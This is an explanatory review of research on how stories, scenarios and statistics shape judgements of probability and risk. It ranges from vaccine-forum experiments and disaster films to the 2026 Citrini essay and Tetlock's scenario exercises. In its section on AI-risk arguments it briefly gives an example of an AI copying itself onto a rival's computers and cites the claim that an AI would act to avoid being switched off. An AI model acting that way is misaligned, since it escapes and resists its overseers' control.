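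Some students first estimated the probability of a bad reaction as a percentage. Others first rated it on a seven-point scale from "almost zero" to "almost certain", or marked on a line how risky the vaccination was. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which measure how strongly the answers followed each source. A coefficient of 0 means no linear relationship, and larger values mean a stronger relationship.

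| What students judged | Weight of the stated rate | Weight of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, as a percentage | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Probability, on a seven-point scale | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Risk, before judging probability | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Risk, after judging probability | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Raising the rate in the posts from 5% to 40% moved the percentage estimates only about a fifth as far as the same change in the official figure did. For risk ratings, the posts had about one and a half times the effect of the official figure. The posts' effect on the seven-point scale was not statistically significant.

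The posts raised and lowered percentage estimates about equally, but they raised risk ratings more than they lowered them. Eight frightening posts alarmed students who had seen a low official rate more than nineteen reassuring posts calmed students who had seen a high one. The posts did not affect the percentage estimates of students who considered themselves good with numbers, but these students' risk ratings were no less affected than those of other students.

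When Betsch and colleagues used all three measures together to predict whether students intended to get vaccinated, only perceived risk helped. A story could therefore change what people plan to do while hardly affecting the probability they would give. The last row of the table suggests estimating the probability before discussing how dangerous something seems, as a simple precaution.

In a second experiment, Betsch and colleagues gave 464 people recruited online an official rate of 20% and either ten or twenty posts. The proportion of posts describing a bad reaction again affected risk ratings, with a weight of 0.38, but its weight for percentage estimates was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. Four bad reactions in ten posts affected risk ratings about as much as eight in twenty, so people apparently form an impression of the overall rate from the stories instead of counting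 the bad ones. If the same pattern holds for disaster scenarios, someone who reads ten of them and no accounts of disasters averted would be judging from a sample in which the rate is 100%.

### When a frightening outcome drowns out the numbers

Stories change risk ratings partly because "risk" includes how bad the outcome would be. A person can believe that a plane crash is less likely than a sprained ankle and still reasonably call the crash the greater risk. Someone who rates a vaccine as riskier after reading about a painful reaction may have learned how unpleasant the reaction is without changing her view of how often it happens.

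In *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, Heard and Rakow (2022) tested whether a frightening outcome also makes people pay less attention to the figures. They showed 85 psychology students graphs of how a risk rises with exposure. Some graphs showed the risk of lung cancer from smoking and others the risk of car crashes from speeding, but the lines were identical. The students rated cancer as the greater risk, and their ratings rose less for cancer than for crashes between the low and high points on the graph.

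The higher ratings for cancer need not be a mistake, since the students also thought cancer was more severe and more likely to kill. The smaller rise is better evidence that fear makes people pay less attention to numbers, though ratings that start high have less room to go up. In a second study with 100 people, the differences were larger when people read the information in a single written statement than when they saw it in a graph.

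Heard and Rakow also describe an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who asked what people would pay to avoid a possible loss. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a short, painful electric shock at the same probabilities, the answers were $7 and $10. The shock became 99 times as likely, but people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid it. They may well have understood both probabilities, so the experiment shows that people failed to use a probability, not necessarily that they misestimated one.

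Feelings may matter less when people estimate how often something happens. *How do people judge risks* tested whether students judged causes of death by recalling cases among people they knew or by relying on their feelings. Recalled cases explained the answers better overall, but feelings had more influence on ratings of perceived risk and on judgements of how much to spend to save a life. Recalled cases were also a fairly good guide to the true frequencies. A person judging a catastrophe that has never happened has no such cases to recall, and so may have to rely on feelings or invented cases.

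### What pooled studies measure

Reviews that combine many experiments find that stories have modest effects, but these reviews rarely separate judgements of an event's probability from other beliefs. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled experiments on whether stories move people towards the views they express, and found average correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. With a correlation of 0.17, the average person who has read a story agrees with its claims more strongly than about 63% of people who haven't. "Beliefs" covers many kinds of claims, such as whether a treatment works, so the figure can't be converted into percentage points of probability.

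Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled direct comparisons between stories and statistics, and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Similarly, the posts in the vaccine experiment mostly changed the judgement that best predicted what students intended to do. Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes outweighed statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or a danger to their own health, and that statistics had more influence otherwise. Technological catastrophes are severe threats, so the finding that statistics have more influence on less emotional topics may not apply to them.

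### A day later

In most of these experiments, people answer within minutes of reading. A minister may decide days after reading a briefing, by which time she has forgotten part of it. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) tested which part people forget.

Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. They knew that every share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%. For one product they then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they read a story about a single review. In one story, a man called Justin leaves a restaurant annoyed after a long wait, a rude waiter and stale fish. Participants gave one estimate immediately and another a day later.

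*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* found that the effect of statistics on beliefs faded by 73% over one day, compared with 32% for stories. A story that initially has less effect than a statistic can therefore have more effect a day later. For example, if a statistic moves an estimate by 20 points and a story moves it by 10, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and about 7 of the story's remain the next day.

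The gap between stories and statistics came mostly from outright forgetting. In a 2022 working paper on the same research, Graeber and colleagues reported that participants failed to recall the information in 73% of cases when it was a statistic and 39% when it was a story. The gap almost disappeared among people who correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive. People easily confuse statistics about different products, but few would confuse the story about Justin's sushi with a story about another product. The gap also grew as participants had to keep track of more products.

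When the researchers asked participants to imagine a typical review after reading a statistic, the immediate estimates stayed the same, but more of the statistic's effect remained a day later. The same technique might help an official remember a base rate, although writing it down would be simpler. If a type of laboratory has one serious leak in 500 years of operation, she could picture 500 such laboratories, with an alarm sounding in one of them during the year.

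### Influence and distortion

A story distorts an estimate of likelihood only if it changes the estimate by more than the evidence in the story warrants. To show distortion, researchers need to know how much the estimate should have changed, and most experiments don't provide that benchmark.

In the vaccine experiment, it is hard to tell whether the posts distorted a reader's estimate, because the right estimate depends on the size of the trial and on who writes on forums. Suppose the official rate of 5% comes from a trial in which 50 of 1,000 people had a bad reaction, and a reader then sees twenty posts, eight of them describing one. Even if she treats the posts as a random sample, the combined rate is 58 out of 1,020, or 5.7%. If her estimate rises to 10%, the posts have distorted it. But if the trial involved only 20 people, one of whom had a reaction, the combined rate is 9 out of 40,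 or 22.5%, and an estimate of 10% is too low. People who have had a bad reaction are also more likely to post about it, so she should give the posts less weight than a random sample.

The evidence in a single story is even harder to measure. In the product experiment, if there are many reviews, one negative review should lower the estimate from 50% to about 33%, and so should a statistic of 4 positive reviews out of 13. But Justin's story also mentions stale fish, and a customer who reads it may reasonably suspect that other diners had the same experience. No formula determines how much further that suspicion should lower the estimate, so an estimate of 25% after reading the story could be sensible or too low.

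Graeber and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each person's estimates over time. Participants received no new information about the products between the two days, so they had no good reason to give the evidence less weight on the second. Suppose one person read the statistic, another read the story, and both gave the correct estimate of 33%. At the average rates of fading, a day later the first person's estimate would be about 45% and the second's about 39%. This distortion comes from forgetting the statistic, and it can occur even if the story was not exaggerated.

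Carroll's election experiment gives a different kind of evidence for distortion. He chose which result each student imagined, and his choice carried no information about who would win. The groups should therefore have given the same answer on average, so the difference between them is an error. But the experiment, like the one with the forecasters in Istanbul, can't show which group was closer to the truth. Students who imagined a Carter victory may have been correcting an earlier tendency to underrate him.

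Researchers can tell whether a story has made people's judgements more accurate when they know the true risk. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues had people imagine a scenario involving the virus and then gave them figures on how common it was in their area. According to the title of the resulting paper, listed in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of the risk. This is evidence for combining stories with local figures, not for using stories alone.

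### Stories that people know are irrelevant

The cleanest test of whether stories distort judgement uses a story that contains no relevant evidence, so the story should not change anyone's estimate. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 1,500 people recruited online. Participants estimated what percentage of analysts had given an imaginary company a positive evaluation. Every percentage was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%.

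For some companies, participants learned only that one analyst thought the company was good or bad. For others, they also read a paragraph of reasons, such as the company's excellent managers. At first they knew there was a 50% chance that the analyst was talking about another company. After giving an estimate, they learned for certain whether the information was relevant. If it was not, they should have returned their estimate to 50%. Accurate answers improved their chances of a $30 bonus, and they had to pass a test on the rules before taking part, including the rule about ignoring irrelevant information.

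After learning that the information was irrelevant, people who had seen only the recommendation were still 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction the recommendation had pointed. People who had also read or watched the story were 4.2 points away, so the story added about 3 points of error. Videos in which an animated analyst spoke the words seemed to add more error than written text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

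Inattention to the correction doesn't explain the result. The story's extra effect was 2.2 points when the researchers displayed the correction next to the question, and 4.4 points when participants had to confirm they had read it. It was still about 3 points when people knew before seeing the information that it was irrelevant. Readers of a novel about nuclear war are in a similar position, since they know from the first page that the events are invented.

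The effect seems to come from the story's praise or criticism. When Musolff and colleagues used more neutral stories, the extra effect fell to 0.9 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They suggest that a favourable story makes people think of other successful companies, and that these examples stay in mind after people discard the story. This explanation resembles ease of recall. Transportation seems less important here, because a short, generic paragraph about managers is unlikely to absorb anyone.

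The error was largest among people who said the story had affected them, so being aware of the influence did not remove it. About a third of the average effect also appeared among people who said the story had not affected them. People were more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation, although their estimates were less accurate. A forecaster's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a scenario has distorted their judgement.

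These errors are small, but participants had no stake in the companies beyond the bonus, and the stories were short and dull. A catastrophe scenario is longer and more frightening, and its readers seldom learn when it is irrelevant. It may also contain real information about how a technology could fail, which should change readers' estimates. The experiment measures only the effect of stories that contain no such information.

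It is also unclear how much stories would shift estimates of rare events. Musolff and colleagues started everyone at 50%, so the 4-point shift they found could mean either that stories add a fixed number of points or that they multiply the odds. If stories add points, a reader who starts at 1% will end at 5.2%, which would be a serious error. If they multiply the odds, moving from 50% to 54.2% means multiplying them by about 1.18, and her estimate will rise only to about 1.2%. To tell which is right, researchers would have to repeat the test with events that people already know are rare.

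## What stories of technological catastrophe have done to beliefs and markets

Films and viral essays about catastrophe can reach millions of people, unlike the short stories in psychologists' experiments. In February 2026, many people blamed one essay for a fall in share prices. Researchers have surveyed the audiences of some of these works and often found that they made people more worried or more willing to act. There is much less evidence that they made people think a disaster was more likely, partly because many researchers didn't ask about likelihood.

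### Two disaster films

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas City and people in the nearby town of Lawrence die slowly of radiation sickness. The social psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that watching it made people more inclined to take part in anti-nuclear activities, but no more convinced that nuclear war was likely. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions.

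The film gives viewers little reason to change how likely they think war is. The war begins in background news bulletins about a crisis in Germany, and viewers never learn which side fired first. Most of the story is about what happens afterwards. Viewers can therefore reasonably worry more about war without thinking it more likely, like people who rate a vaccine as riskier after reading about a painful reaction.

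Viewers of *The Day After* also disagreed about what policy should follow from it. Anti-nuclear campaigners who watched it wanted fewer weapons. President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

In the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, melting ice shuts down an ocean current that warms the North Atlantic, and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinema-goers about the film in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006). Viewers became more concerned about climate change, and many said they wanted to do something about it. But they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had before seeing the film.

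Lowe and colleagues found that viewers had trouble distinguishing the film's science from its fiction. Scientists worry that the current could weaken, but over decades or longer. A viewer who knows it is absurd for the current to stop in a week, as it does in the film, may also dismiss the risk of gradual weakening. A scenario can therefore make a real danger seem less likely by exaggerating it.

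An American survey by Anthony Leiserowitz gave a different result. About half of the film's viewers said it had made them more worried about global warming, and viewers thought several effects of warming were more likely than non-viewers did. However, people who already expected the worst may have been more likely to see the film. The British survey is less open to this objection because everyone in it had chosen to see the film, but it mainly captured their immediate reactions.

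### Writing yourself into a disaster

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories in which the participant is the main character, unlike a film, which shows everyone the same characters. Their program, built on large language models, asks a person about her life and then writes the opening of a story in which a disaster affects her. She continues the story for six or seven minutes. When she pauses, the program suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

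The first experiment had 1,007 participants, all adults recruited online. Some used the program to write about needing a medical specialist and learning that the wait was 14 months because the government had cut funding for training. Others read a story that previous researchers had used to encourage support for science, in which a new therapy cured a girl's cancer. A third group used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

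The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same three groups but was about a cyberattack on satellites. Participants wrote about the days after the attack, when their maps, phones and bank cards stopped working. The comparison story came from a NATO workshop.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more strongly people who wrote about themselves responded than each of the other groups did. "Closeness" means how relevant and easy to imagine the risk felt, and "policy attitudes" means views such as how much the government should spend on it.

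| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Policy attitudes, satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations means the average person who wrote about her own life felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the other story. The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments, but policy attitudes changed much more for satellites. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had written about the attack rated the importance of satellite security to them at 83 on average, compared with 72 for readers and 69 for people who had written about something else. The 0.10 difference for science funding was not statistically significant.

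Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In that experiment, attitudes hardly changed except among people who knew little about the subject. The questions may also explain part of the gap. One of the two questions about science asked how much American science had benefited people over the past decade, and people have no reason to change their answer to that after reading about an imaginary future cut. The second experiment used seven different questions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of settled opinions.

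Neither experiment measured how likely people thought an attack was. The researchers asked whether people could imagine the effects of an attack, whether it felt concrete and whether it seemed relevant to their lives. They also asked whether events would unfold as in the story, but they told people to assume that the scenario was happening to them, so this question was about the consequences of an attack rather than its likelihood.

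Many participants seem to have learned something about those consequences. One, who wrote "I didn't think I did" about depending on satellites, discovered how many everyday services used them. Others noticed that they never kept cash at home. These people had good reason to think that an attack would harm them more than they had assumed. If a person still thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack, but raises her estimate of the chance that it would leave her without money from 20% to 80%, the chance of both happening quadruples from 0.2% to 0.8%.

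Details also made some participants doubt the story. Some said the thought of waiting 14 months had affected them, while others found it unrealistic. Of 78 substantive criticisms of the satellite exercise, 29 were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet policy attitudes changed more in that experiment, so such doubts don't necessarily stop a story from influencing what people want done. Participants gave all of these answers immediately after writing, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted.

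### Arguments about AI are not stories

Studies of how people respond to warnings about AI have mostly used arguments, headlines and expert predictions rather than stories. A story describes particular events in order, such as a company's AI copying itself onto a rival's computers in March. An argument gives reasons for a general claim, such as the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Many scenarios, including *AI 2027*, contain both, but a study that used only arguments can't show how a story would have affected people.

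*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who had thought Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI far too low, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

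About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median estimate rose by one range, from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

A median can jump when very few people change their minds. Suppose five people give estimates of 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%. If one person changes their estimate from 50% to 70%, the median rises from 50% to 70%, while the mean rises only from 54% to 58%.

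Even the smaller change is hard to interpret. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker the audience had just heard, who was also one of the two researchers. The attendees had chosen to come to an event about human extinction, and their estimates were already high compared with those of AI researchers, who gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey. That survey asked a similar question, but without the assumption about unimpeded companies.

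Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the As-If Machine results for science funding, where people who knew less also changed their attitudes more. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people whose views had changed might have been more likely to call themselves newcomers.

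People who already know the arguments may hardly change their minds even after weeks of debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Half were AI experts worried about the risk, and most of the others were superforecasters who doubted it. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the worried group still put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

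The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They agreed much more about longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly things would go wrong. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so people with less firm views might have moved more.

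Brief warnings also had modest effects in two larger studies of the public. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as discrimination, and others about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present harms. This counts against the claim that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. The experiments are weak evidence about the effects of scenarios, because a headline contains no sequence of events for a reader to imagine.

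The other study asked people directly what they expected. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave some of 2,440 American adults a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts had little effect on when people expected AI to take jobs or which government policies they supported. Worry rose slightly. The university's account first attributes this to the earlier dates but later reports a significant increase only for 2060. The researchers suggested that 2060 may have been more believable.

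An essay published two years later also described AI replacing office workers, but as a story. Its apparent effects were much larger, although they were on share prices rather than survey answers.

### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and said it wanted to explore a possibility that had received too little attention.

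In the story, AI agents become good enough to replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more. Well-paid office workers who have been laid off stop spending and default on their mortgages. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

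The essay spread quickly on social media. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, as CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) reported. Some companies' shares fell much further. The figures below come from *Stock Market Update* and Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles*.

| Company | Business | Fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|
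| IBM | Computing | 13.1% |
| KKR | Private investment | 8.9% |
| Capital One | Banking and cards | 8.8% |
| American Express | Cards | 7.2% |
| Ares Management | Private investment and credit | 7.0% |
| DoorDash | Food delivery | More than 6.5% |

Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Newsquawk, a financial news service, noted that the essay had identified payments, software and private credit as highly exposed, and all three fell that day. This gives the idea some support, because a general fear about the economy wouldn't obviously affect those three industries in particular.

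But investors also had other news to consider. President Trump had raised his new temporary tariffs from 10% to 15% over the weekend. IBM's fall, the largest in the table, came as the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language used on many IBM machines. KKR and Ares were already under pressure because another investment firm, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

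Shares in companies that AI might harm had also been falling for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traced a series of sell-offs to 30 January, when Anthropic released tools for office tasks such as sales and marketing. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February because of similar fears. That fall was larger than the one on 23 February and came ten days before the essay was published.

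The timing on Monday is ambiguous too. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, noted that the index opened almost flat and briefly rose before falling, although the essay had been public since Sunday. Perhaps many investors read it only that morning, or perhaps they sold for another reason and journalists used the essay to explain the fall. Sosnick wrote only that the essay "is said to be" the immediate cause.

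### Citadel Securities' reply

On Tuesday the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight mocked how confidently people were drawing conclusions from a hypothetical story when economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of people using AI every day at work was stable. These figures are evidence against imminent mass layoffs, but weaker evidence about 2028, because companies could start replacing workers later.

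He argued that if companies later tried to automate most office work, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise. Once a computer cost more than an employee for a given task, companies would keep the employee. He also expected regulation and the expense of reorganising to slow adoption, as they have with earlier technologies.

Flight also objected that output can't keep rising while total demand collapses, because someone has to buy what the economy produces. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, of which households buy $70 and everyone else buys $30. If output rises to $110 while household spending falls to $50, then companies, the government and foreign buyers must double their spending to $60. The essay needs to explain who these buyers would be, because without them output would fall too.

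Workers could still do badly. Lichtenberg describes a partial defence of the essay based on the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain's industrial revolution when wages stagnated even though output per person grew and the national accounts balanced. A similar pause could leave many people unable to pay their mortgages even if total demand for goods stayed high.

The rebuttal ends with a list of five things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a lasting collapse in demand: adoption accelerates, AI replaces nearly all labour, governments do nothing, investment absorbs almost none of the profits, and computing power grows without limit. By the conjunction rule, a collapse that needs all five can be no more likely than the least likely of them.

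But a shareholder in a card company could lose money long before all five had happened. According to Sosnick, the essay described AI agents disrupting businesses that rely on customers' habits, such as card networks and delivery services. An agent that compares every delivery app before ordering dinner could cut DoorDash's profits even in an economy with full employment. Flight's strong case against an economic collapse mostly did not address this narrower danger.

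### Why a falling price doesn't prove a distortion

A share price depends on how investors weigh many possible futures, so it can fall sharply even if they all think the worst one is unlikely. Suppose a share in a card company is worth $100 if its business continues as normal, and $30 if AI agents learn to avoid its fees. Investors who put the chance of the second outcome at 5% will pay

0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $30 = $96.50.

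If they raise that chance to 15%, they will pay $89.50. That is a drop of 7.3%, about as much as American Express fell, even though investors still think there is an 85% chance that the company will be fine.

This could be a sensible reaction to the essay. An investor who had never considered that software might choose how people pay has learned of another way a loss could happen, just as the forecasters in Istanbul might have learned from the invasion of Poland. She has noticed an implication of facts she already knew, without receiving any new facts about the company. If she raised her estimate of the risk only because the essay was gripping, the price would fall by the same amount, but the fall would be a distortion.

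The same reasoning applies to the whole market. In the essay, the S&P 500 peaks at about 8,000 in late 2026 and then falls 38%, to just under 5,000. The index stood at roughly 7,000 before the essay appeared, so the imagined crash would leave it about 29% lower. If the essay caused all of Monday's 1% fall, and investors had previously ignored the possibility of such a crash, they were now acting as if its probability was 3% to 4%, far lower than if they had treated the story as a forecast.

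Prices can also fall without anyone changing their view of the future. A trader who thinks the essay is nonsense may still sell on Monday morning because she expects its other readers to sell that afternoon. Others may think the crash is no more likely than before but demand a lower price for bearing a risk that now frightens them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, quotes economists who worried that individual investors were reacting this way to rumours and viral posts. He also notes that the S&P 500 was down less than 2% over the month, so investors were mostly moving money between companies rather than out of the market.

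If fear distorted the prices, they should tend to recover once people stop talking about the essay, whereas a fall caused by a real insight should tend to last. One episode can't show which of these happened, because other news soon moves the same shares. Researchers would need to study many such essays and compare the companies each one named with similar companies it left out.

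## Whether scenario exercises make forecasts more accurate

The Citrini essay presented investors with a single scenario written by someone else. Scenario planners deliberately work through several, and some consultants sell the method as a cure for overconfidence.

A scenario exercise can affect a forecaster's confidence, coherence or accuracy. Confidence is how sure she is of her answer. Coherence is whether her estimates obey the rules of probability, for example by adding up to 100%. Accuracy is how close her estimates come to what happens. If she gives the ruling party a 95% chance of winning an election and its rivals 5%, she is confident and coherent, but her forecast is very inaccurate if the party loses. Researchers can measure confidence and coherence on the day of the exercise, but they may have to wait decades to check accuracy.

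### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Mind Wide Open*, on Bet On It, that the experts imagined possible futures for the Japanese economy and the possible breakup of Canada. They started with a broad possibility, such as the end of Canada, and explored increasingly specific ways it could happen. In one scenario, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta leans toward the United States.

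Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's added up to 158%. Support theory predicts this kind of error. LeCompte notes in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse, and that imagining a change raised estimates more than imagining the status quo.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but scenarios inflated their estimates more than those of hedgehogs. Foxes who specialised in the country they were judging were affected most, perhaps because they knew enough to make every path seem convincing. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities.

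A forecaster whose probabilities add up to 158% can bring the total down to 100% by dividing each one by 1.58, but this doesn't necessarily make her forecast more accurate.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| Canada splits into several countries | 10% | 32% | 20% |
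| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

For a question with several outcomes, Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. If Canada stays together, the forecaster scores 0.14 with her first estimates, 0.37 with her inflated ones and 0.38 after scaling them. Scaling makes her estimates coherent again but does not restore their accuracy. If Canada splits into several countries, though, the exercise improves her score from 1.34 to 0.98.

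When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their estimates from before the exercise (70%, 20% and 10% in this example). Foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during it (50%, 30% and 20%).

According to Caplan, the exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte describes the evidence that it reduced accuracy as limited. The exercises covered only two countries, and a method that makes people take change more seriously will seem to reduce accuracy wherever little changes. There is stronger evidence that the exercise made the forecasts less coherent, because probabilities that total 158% are inconsistent whatever happens to Canada.

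### Several scenarios and confidence

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two earlier experiments with students that reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence in forecasts. Paul Schoemaker (1993) had business students forecast figures that mattered to a strategic issue they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges around their forecasts, which indicates lower confidence. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) had psychology students make forecasts reaching 50 years ahead, on subjects such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

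The business students knew their subjects better, which might explain the difference. But Schoemaker's study had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges because they were answering a second time.

A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow. A student whose 90% ranges contain the true figure half the time should widen them, but widening ranges that already contain it 90% of the time only makes them less informative. The opposite results on confidence therefore can't show which group of students made better forecasts.

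Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops at American transport agencies with freight company executives, government planners and other specialists. The experts judged which roads, railways, ports and other projects each agency should invest in over the next 30 years. Each expert answered a questionnaire before the workshop, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and a third time after seeing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

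Experts at a state transport department changed 55% of their judgements between the first questionnaire and the last, counting changes in either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Experts at an ocean port changed 69%. Yet overall confidence hardly moved; at the port, it averaged 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after. No comparison group filled in the questionnaires without a workshop, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

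Changes after the first scenario followed a clearer pattern. Experts in each scenario voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. The table shows how their own recommendations at the port changed, omitting judgements that stayed the same.

| Group's verdict on the investment in that scenario | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% | 37% |
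| Wasteful | 70 | 31% | 69% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% | 52% |

The researchers randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation, so an expert's scenario was no evidence of which future was coming. The questionnaire asked whether the agency should make each investment, and the answer depends on many possible futures. Yet the experts' answers tended to move towards what would suit the one scenario they had spent the morning on. Part of this pattern may have another cause, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful, and an argument that persuaded a group in one scenario might have persuaded it in any other.

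Experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it 37% of the time after one scenario, compared with 71% for all judgements at the port. This is partly because experts who were already certain couldn't become more confident. But it also suggests that a single scenario may have the least effect on the people who most need to become less confident.

In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between committing money to particular projects and more flexible ways of investing. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after they considered several scenarios. Preferring flexibility makes sense for people who have just seen how different the future could be, but it doesn't show that their forecasts improved. Nobody can yet check which investments will prove useful over 30 years.

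### When an alternative weakens the first story

Considering another outcome can correct a judgement that relies too heavily on one story. The clearest case in Tetlock's work involves hindsight bias, people's tendency, once they know what happened, to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. An expert who gave a coup a 40% chance might recall saying 65% after it succeeded. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about the conditions experts had actually faced moved their recollections partway back to their original forecasts. But when experts imagined a range of alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and foxes made the largest errors.

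When people judge a past event in hindsight, the outcome they know about dominates their thinking, so considering alternatives moves their estimate in the right direction. Considering alternatives may also help a forecaster who has just read a gripping scenario. But if no single scenario dominates her thinking, imagining more of them may raise all her estimates.

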